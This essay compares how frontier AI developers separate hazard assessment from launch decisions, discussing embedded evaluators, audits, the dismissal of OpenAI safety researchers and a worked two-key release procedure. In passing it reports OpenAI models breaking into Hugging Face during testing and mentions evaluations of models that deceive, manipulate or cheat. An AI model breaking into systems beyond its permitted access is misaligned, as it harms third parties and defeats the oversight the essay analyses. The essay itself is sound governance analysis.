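The argument works better for some hazards than for others. Suppose 100 criminals want a model's help with a cyberattack, and 95 of them would use a rival's equally capable model if they couldn't get this one. Withholding the model then stops at most five, while depriving everyone else of its benefits. Marginal risk is a sensible measure here because one model can substitute for another.

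The argument makes much less sense for accidents inside a company. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests, and a rival's model would not have done so in their place. If five developers each run an independent 1% risk of a catastrophic accident, the total risk is 4.9%. If one stops, the total falls to 3.9%, so stopping removes nearly all the risk that developer was adding. Other developers' recklessness is therefore no excuse in this case. Neither framework limits the argument to hazards where criminals can switch to another model. OpenAI's clause covers every category the company tracks, including AI that improves itself.

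When marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic additionally requires both its board and the Trust to explicitly approve the Risk Report. If Anthropic concludes that the industry is imposing a high level of risk and relies even partly on marginal risk, the report must also explain how competitors compare and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

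Executives are most likely to talk themselves into a risk when a competitor is about to take it anyway, so this is a good place for an extra check. But the scaling officer interprets the policy, so the executives whose decision would go to the Trust have a large say in whether marginal risk played a major role, and therefore in whether the extra approval is required. They could describe a launch as justified mainly by its benefits and keep the decision to themselves. The approval is also tied to a Risk Report, which Anthropic doesn't publish with every launch.

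### Benefits to the world and to the company

In each Risk Report, Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The introduction to the policy specifies benefits "to the world", which rules out counting profit for its own sake. But when the company relies on marginal risk, the benefits it may discuss include its mission and its ability to contribute to safety research and policy. Anthropic can contribute more to both if its models sell well, so commercial success can still count as a public benefit.

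Suppose a launch would bring $3 billion of benefits to users and $4 billion of expected harm to other people. On those figures, it isn't justified. If the company adds that staying at the frontier will let it do safety research worth $2 billion to the world, the benefits rise to $5 billion and the launch passes. It passes only because of the research estimate, which is the figure outsiders would find hardest to check.

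The argument may still be right. A company without a frontier model can't easily study one, and Anthropic has published a good deal of research that others use. But any developer can claim to be the one whose presence makes the race safer, and they can't all be right. If a Risk Report listed the benefits of the company's own position separately, readers could see whether the conclusion holds without them.

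Anthropic acknowledges elsewhere in its policy that safety goals "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". It publishes those goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap partly to put pressure on itself to meet them.

On paper, OpenAI keeps benefits out of the hazard finding more cleanly than Anthropic does. Apart from the baseline set by other companies, OpenAI's advisers consider only the model's capabilities, the harm those could cause and the safeguards. The chief executive can then weigh whatever seems relevant. At Anthropic, the same two people approve the risk assessment and decide whether the company should go ahead.

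The chief executive's view of the benefits therefore matters a great deal at OpenAI. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman describe AI development from commercial, national and human perspectives. From the commercial perspective, they credit competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. These public benefits are also reasons for OpenAI to keep launching models.

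### The other large developers

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI also published frameworks in 2025, with less detail about who can overrule whom. Companies revise these documents often (Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026), so the descriptions of the five companies' frameworks apply to the 2025 texts.

Google DeepMind's staff write a safety case when a model reaches one of the company's capability thresholds, and an internal governance body, such as the AGI Safety Council, must find the case adequate before general release. Google DeepMind also warns in its framework that one company's security measures lose much of their value to society unless the rest of the industry adopts them, a milder form of Anthropic's argument.

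At Meta, research or product teams review the residual risk, with reviewers from other fields as needed. A leadership team then asks for more testing, requires more safeguards or approves the release. A product team can therefore help judge the hazards of its own product.

Microsoft leaves the decision to the executives in charge of its AI governance programme, or their delegates. That is better than leaving it to the head of a product, but the executives still work for a company that wants to sell the model. Staff must show them that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, so they receive the hazard finding already combined with the case for launching.

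When a model crosses a threshold, Amazon's testing team must report it to the company's lawyers, the chief security officer and the senior vice president responsible for developing it. This makes it hard for the development team to hide a bad result. Amazon's senior leaders then decide whether to launch the model.

xAI's framework sets numerical limits for some tests, which gives outsiders something definite to check. It also provides for particular people to take responsibility for particular risks, but it doesn't clearly give any of them the power to stop a release.

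| Developer | Who tests and states the finding | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | Who appoints the assessors | Separation on paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unspecified staff test; Safety Advisory Group states the finding | Chief executive or delegate | Board | Chief executive or delegate | Partly separate finding; separate power to reverse |
| Anthropic | In-house experts test and draft; chief executive and scaling officer approve | Chief executive and scaling officer; also board and Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Not specified | Not specified | Partly separate decision |
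| Google DeepMind | Staff write a safety case | Internal governance body | Not specified | Not specified | Partly separate decision |
| Meta | Research or product teams, with other reviewers as needed | Leadership team | Not specified | Not specified | None guaranteed |
| Microsoft | Staff make a recommendation | Executives in charge of AI governance, or delegates | General board oversight | Not specified | Partly separate decision |
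| Amazon | Testing team | Senior leadership | Not specified | Not specified | Partly separate evidence |
| xAI | People responsible for each risk, with unclear powers | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | None guaranteed |

None of the seven frameworks guarantees that the people who test for hazards are independent of the people who want to launch. Amazon comes closest by sending bad results outside the development team. Several of the other companies use outside testers but don't promise to do so every time. A company may do more than its framework requires, but staff can't rely on a voluntary practice when a launch is late and an executive wants to abandon that practice.

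OpenAI has the clearest separate finding, because its framework gives a named group the job of judging whether the safeguards are good enough. But the chief executive chooses the group and can overrule it or decide without it, so the finding's independence depends on the chief executive. Anthropic's finding is less separate than OpenAI's, but its decision is more separate because the Trust must approve it in some cases. This approval is required only if marginal risk played a major role, and it is the only case in the table where people with no financial stake in the company must agree before the company goes ahead.

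## How independent assessors could be set up, inside and outside the company

A developer that calls its hazard assessors independent may mean only that they work in a different department from the product team. An outsider can check the answers to eight narrower questions more easily than a general claim of independence.

| Part of independence | What to ask | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
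| Appointment and dismissal | Who can hire, move or fire the assessor? | The head of research can reassign the assessor at any time |
| Pay | What makes the assessor's income rise? | Launch bonuses or a large holding of company shares |
| Budget | Who decides how many staff and how much computing power the assessor gets? | The product team pays for the tests |
| Reporting line | Who hears the finding first? | An executive can edit it before the board sees it |
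| Access to evidence | Can the assessor see what the builders see and talk to anyone? | The builders choose which results to hand over |
| Stop authority | Which steps have to wait for the assessor's agreement? | The launch goes ahead if the assessor hasn't finished |
| Appeal | Who settles a disagreement, and how quickly? | The appeal goes to the executive who wanted the launch |
| Publication | What can the assessor tell the public, and when? | The developer can veto or delay the report |

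Strength in one part of an assessor's independence doesn't make up for weakness in another. An assessor who can stop a launch but sees only selected results has to approve models without knowing what the other results show. Thiokol had both the data and the power to stop the Challenger launch, but its income came from NASA.

No single assessor is likely to be strong on all eight. Employees usually have the best access, while outsiders can publish more easily and don't depend on the developer for promotion. Most proposals therefore combine the two.

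### Builders, overseers and auditors

Many large companies, especially banks, divide responsibility for risk among three groups, or "lines". *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) applies this three lines model to AI. The builders, who make and sell the product, remain ultimately responsible for its risks. The overseers are specialists who help the builders manage those risks and challenge their decisions. The auditors check whether the whole arrangement works and report directly to the board instead of to management.

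At an AI developer, the builders might write a classifier to block questions about weapons, and the overseers would test whether it works. An auditor would check whether the overseers tested the final version, recorded their failed runs and had as much time as the company promised in its framework. Auditors don't normally decide on launches. The hazard assessors discussed so far are mostly overseers.

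Schuett mainly argues that boards know too little. Outside directors work part time and depend for information on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. An audit chief can tell the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's estimate of how large a risk is. Schuett's example is the OpenAI board that fired Sam Altman in 2023, whose members reportedly felt he had withheld important information. He adds that nobody can say whether an auditor would have changed what happened.

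Auditors could also look for bias in the tests. The people who develop a model often test it during training, and they have reasons to play down a worrying result. Schuett suggests that auditors sit in on discussions of results and try to predict later results from early ones, to learn how much the tests reveal. They could also check whether staff follow the intent of the company's safety framework or only meet its formal requirements, and take confidential complaints from employees who fear retaliation.

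He concedes that auditors slow things down, that executives find informal ways to influence them, and that few people understand both auditing and AI. He responds to the concern about delay by arguing that rushing can be expensive. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But Bard's mistakes were a readiness failure, which companies already have a strong reason to avoid.

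*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three things auditors could examine: the model itself, the systems around it, such as access controls and monitoring, and the company's governance, including who can override a release decision. Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it is expensive and the results go out of date quickly as people invent new jailbreaks. Governance audits are cheaper and stay valid longer because reporting lines change less often than models. They are also the best way to find out whether hazard assessors are as independent as the company says.

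Scheduling audits is harder because major models come out so often. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would come after about three launches. They suggest auditing different things at different intervals. They also favour a permanent audit chief inside the company who brings in outside specialists, because fewer people would then know the most sensitive secrets.

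Anthropic has promised something like a governance audit. About once a year, it will commission outsiders to check whether it followed its policy's main procedures. The review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so reviewers could confirm that two executives approved a Risk Report without judging whether the approval was justified.

### Commitment 8

Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice accept Commitment 8, which covers who is responsible for severe risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, lists the responsibilities as oversight, ownership, support and assurance. A board committee might oversee how the company handles risk, while executives own particular risks and a risk officer supports and monitors them. An internal auditor or an outside firm would assure the board that the process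 is adequate. This arrangement is close to the three lines model, with a board overseeing the three lines.

The code also describes an arrangement it presumes to be adequate, in which the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. A chief science officer who also serves as scaling officer, as Anthropic's did from October 2024, doesn't fit this description, but a company can show that it complies in other ways.

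Commitment 8 also requires signatories to give these people adequate resources and to promote a healthy attitude to risk. It therefore concerns budgets and reporting lines, but it doesn't give anyone a veto over a launch. Gomez and colleagues note that the commitment lets companies decide who provides the assurance and how.

### Risk officers at American banks

There is some evidence that powerful risk officers make a difference. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored more than 70 large American bank holding companies on the strength of their risk management from 1995 to 2010. The score covered whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covered how often the board's risk committee met and whether its outside directors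 had banking experience.

The main measure of risk was a bank's average share-price loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 13 days. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis lost less on such days during the crisis, and had fewer bad loans and better returns. Across the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with smaller extreme losses in the next.

This doesn't prove that the risk officers caused the difference, because a cautious bank may both hire a strong risk officer and make safer loans. Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself over time, which rules out permanent differences between banks as the explanation, but not a cautious new chief executive who makes both changes at once.

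The study also measured losses to shareholders rather than harm to third parties. Its most useful lesson for AI developers may be that a risk officer's status matters. Giving someone the title is easy, but paying that person nearly as much as the chief executive suggests that the company expects other managers to listen.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed less than five months apart, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

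The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft designs in the United States, and the law lets it delegate much of this work to employees of the manufacturer. About 1,500 Boeing employees could act for the FAA, overseen by an FAA office of about 45 staff. Boeing paid these employees and, since 2009, had chosen them itself, subject to FAA oversight.

A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a 2012 simulator test, and had judged the result catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of those who answered said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

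These employees had expertise, access to evidence and legal authority. But Boeing controlled their appointment, pay and careers, and their findings usually went through Boeing managers. An AI developer that gave its own staff a regulator's powers without changing who they answered to would repeat this arrangement.

An expert committee appointed by the US transportation secretary defended delegation in January 2020, reporting that the system was effective and worth keeping. The FAA could hardly hire enough engineers to replace Boeing's, and aviation became very safe while manufacturers did much of the checking. The House committee also found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, so using only government staff would not have solved every problem.

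Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in 2020. The FAA now has to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf. They can talk to the agency directly, and their managers may not interfere with the work, although Boeing still pays them.

### Anthropic's outside reviewers

Outsiders can avoid much of the pressure that Boeing's employees faced, if the developer doesn't control them in other ways. Anthropic has set unusually specific conflict-of-interest rules for people who review its Risk Reports. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the reviewers and their superiors can have a financial interest in Anthropic, and none of these people can be a relative, partner or housemate of an Anthropic employee. Anthropic also looks for reviewers whose revenue and reputation don't depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the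 choice of reviewer.

However, a full outside review is compulsory in only two situations. The first is when the Trust asks for one. The second is when the Risk Report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, so an overly optimistic judgement could also remove the duty to have outsiders check it.

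The review can also come late. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the scaling officer have normally approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

In October 2026 Anthropic went beyond these rules when it announced employee-like access for a team from METR (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members have company equipment and desks in the office, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions, but it can require some redactions.

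METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it described the important gaps. Readers therefore know what kinds of evidence are missing, but they can't check the reasoning.

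METR had met less interference, although its formal rights were weaker. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing. They had worked only from the internal version of the report. Deeper access improves an assessment but also exposes the assessor to more secrets, so the public may see a smaller share of the evidence. One remedy is to give the full assessment to somebody with the power to act on it.

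METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models in use on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a real check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded assessors to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors.

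Gyges is right about a company's power to dismiss its assessors. But that power is less useful to the company once the assessors can publish, because dismissing METR after a critical report would be news. The risk of public embarrassment does restrain companies, though it depends on continued attention from journalists, customers and governments.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether AI models work against their developers' intentions, Transluce is a nonprofit that investigates how models behave, and Goodfire examines models' inner workings. Altman had promised in September that independent assessors would get "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* makes clear that Transluce's access is not comparable.

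Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's tests of whether models deceive, manipulate or cheat. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs, must approve the staff who take part, and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should discourage unreasonable refusals.

OpenAI will see Transluce's report before publication and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That leaves a serious gap, because the restriction would cover a model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. But the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, will receive the full findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it directly. This is a reasonable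 compromise if the committee uses its powers.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under the publication terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, Apollo would have to find the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report that. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing one person's mistake as fact, but it gives the company some control over its employees' testimony.

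Goodfire's assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An assessor may have a reason to please a developer that might buy it, although Goodfire apparently preferred to stay independent.

Critics object most to the limits on assessors' conversations with employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.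 OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

OpenAI can also ask the assessors to delay publication. A delay gives the company time to fix a security flaw before criminals read about it, but a report on a model's hazards is much less useful after the launch. A fixed limit on delays would balance security and timely reporting better than case-by-case requests.

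Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier. Embedded assessors can look at training runs and how staff respond to alarms, but they don't make decisions.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Before those agreements, a dispute at OpenAI showed how much embedded assessment depends on employees feeling free to talk. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), The Wall Street Journal broke the story on October 1, the researchers published an open letter on October 8, and OpenAI responded the next day.

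OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, notes that OpenAI did not give more specific reasons.

The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak said he was told he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping it possible to monitor AI systems, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

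Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages and the policies. A company with valuable secrets has to be able to dismiss people who leak them, and a sincere concern for safety doesn't make every disclosure acceptable. But OpenAI investigated employees over contact with an organisation that was investigating OpenAI. Even if every finding against them was correct, colleagues who don't know exactly what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to say nothing to outside assessors. The researchers said in their letter that this was already happening.

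The pre-approved list that Von Arx criticises might help the employees on it, because they know they are allowed to talk, but it does nothing for an engineer who isn't on it and has seen something alarming. A developer could instead write down which subjects any employee may discuss with embedded assessors, and have a board committee review the dismissal of anyone who had recently spoken to them. Anthropic promises to protect from retaliation staff who report breaches of its policy, but that promise covers internal reports, not conversations with outsiders.

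### Objections to separate assessors

The people who build a model usually know the most about it. An assessor who arrives a month before launch may miss a weakness that any of the engineers could have pointed out, and Schuett's worry about the shortage of qualified people applies to outside assessors too. Assessors can draw on the builders' knowledge and still make the final finding themselves. The builders can run most of the tests, as Boeing's engineers did, while assessors choose some of the tests, watch others and repeat a random sample, as the engineers in Gujarat did.

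A separate unit can also end up writing reports that nobody reads. Executives who find it annoying can cut its budget or promote somebody agreeable to run it. Authority to stop a launch makes the unit hard to ignore, because the launch can't proceed until someone has dealt with its concerns, but it also increases the incentive to capture the unit. A fixed term for its head, a budget that only the board can cut and outside assessors who publish their own view would make capture harder. These safeguards would not help much if the board wanted the unit to be weak.

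Companies can easily underestimate the risk that product teams will stop caring about hazards once an independent assessor is checking for them. Suppose a product team catches 80% of serious problems, and a new assessor catches 70% of those the team misses. Together they catch 94%. If the team relaxes because it now sees hazards as someone else's job, and its own rate falls to 40%, the combined rate drops to 82%, only two percentage points better than the team did alone. Under the three lines model, the product team stays responsible for risk. A company can reinforce this by recording each serious problem that the assessor found and the team missed. Counting these misses in the team's performance reviews would give it a reason to look for problems before the assessor does.

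An assessor with a veto may become too cautious, because people would blame the assessor for a disaster but few patients would learn that a delayed model could have helped diagnose them. Paying assessors for launches would give them a financial reason to overlook hazards, so it is better to narrow the veto. The board can set the hazard standard in advance, require a written reason for every hold, and have each hold expire after a few weeks unless the assessor renews it by citing new evidence or unfinished tests. A developer could withhold evidence and wait for the hold to expire, so the hold should stay in place until the developer supplies the evidence it owes.

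Some critics would point out that somebody still has to weigh benefits against hazards after the two assessments are separated. Even a fixed hazard standard reflects an earlier judgement about how much risk is worth taking, just as a toaster standard has to allow hot wires. But if the assessor states the hazard finding before anyone weighs it against the benefits, the person who decides to accept the risk has to do so openly. It also matters who does the weighing, because a public authority would be better placed than even a director with no shares to judge risks to people outside the company.

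### One release with two keys

The procedure below combines these parts for an invented company that wants to release a model on June 1. The release needs two approvals, called keys. The head of product holds the readiness key, and the head of hazard assessment holds the hazard key. Neither can use the other's key, and the company delays the launch if either hasn't finished. Only the board's safety committee, whose members own no company shares, can dismiss the head of hazard assessment or cut the assessment budget.

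In January, while the model is still training, the committee approves a standard for biological weapons risk. The product fails if five outside specialists, given a combined 200 hours, can get dangerous help from it despite its safeguards.

Training ends in March. Staff can't use the model yet, because internal use also requires the hazard key. The head of hazard assessment approves internal use after checking the security of the weights and the sandboxes.

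In the April readiness tests, users prefer the new model to the old one in 58% of comparisons, and it costs less to run. The head of product gives the readiness approval on May 8 without seeing any hazard results, although the hazard assessors see the readiness results.

The specialists begin on May 11. After 130 hours of combined work, one of them gets past the safeguards. The assessors record a failure, and the product team has a new classifier ready by May 22.

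The head of product proposes another 200 hours of testing, which would finish on May 29, in time for the launch. The head of hazard assessment wants 400. If the repair did nothing and specialists still got through once every 130 hours on average, there would be a 21% chance (e^(−200/130)) that none would get through in 200 hours, and about a 5% chance in 400. But the longer test would finish on June 5 and delay the launch by a week.

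The head of product objects that the delay will cost $10 million, that very few criminals could manage 130 hours of expert work, and that the January standard was 200 hours. She also points out that one success is a poor basis for estimating a rate. The head of hazard assessment agrees but says the estimate could be wrong in either direction. If the true rate were one success every 400 hours, an unrepaired product would pass even the longer test 37% of the time. He adds that once an expert has spent 130 hours finding a jailbreak, anyone can copy it in a minute.

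Neither side gives way, so on May 25 the head of product appeals to the safety committee. The longer test starts the same day so that the appeal doesn't delay it. Each side submits two pages. The committee can consider benefits to users and the public but not the company's revenue, and it must decide within three days. An outside assessor sees the same evidence and gives the committee a separate opinion.

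On May 28 the committee confirms the hold on general release. It also notices that most of the early benefits would go to business customers who don't need help with biology, so it asks whether those customers could have a version that blocks all biology. The assessors spend a day trying to get around the block, fail, and give hazard approval to that version only. It goes on sale on June 1.

The committee could instead have overruled the head of hazard assessment, but its members would have had to sign a statement of the risk they were accepting and why. They would have had to send it to the outside assessor, who could publish a response. The head of hazard assessment would not have had to give his approval or pretend to agree.

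The specialists finish their 400 hours on June 5 without getting past the safeguards. The hazard key turns that afternoon, and the full product goes on sale on June 8. In July the company publishes the hours tested, the failure in May, both sides' arguments and the committee's vote, but not how the jailbreak worked.
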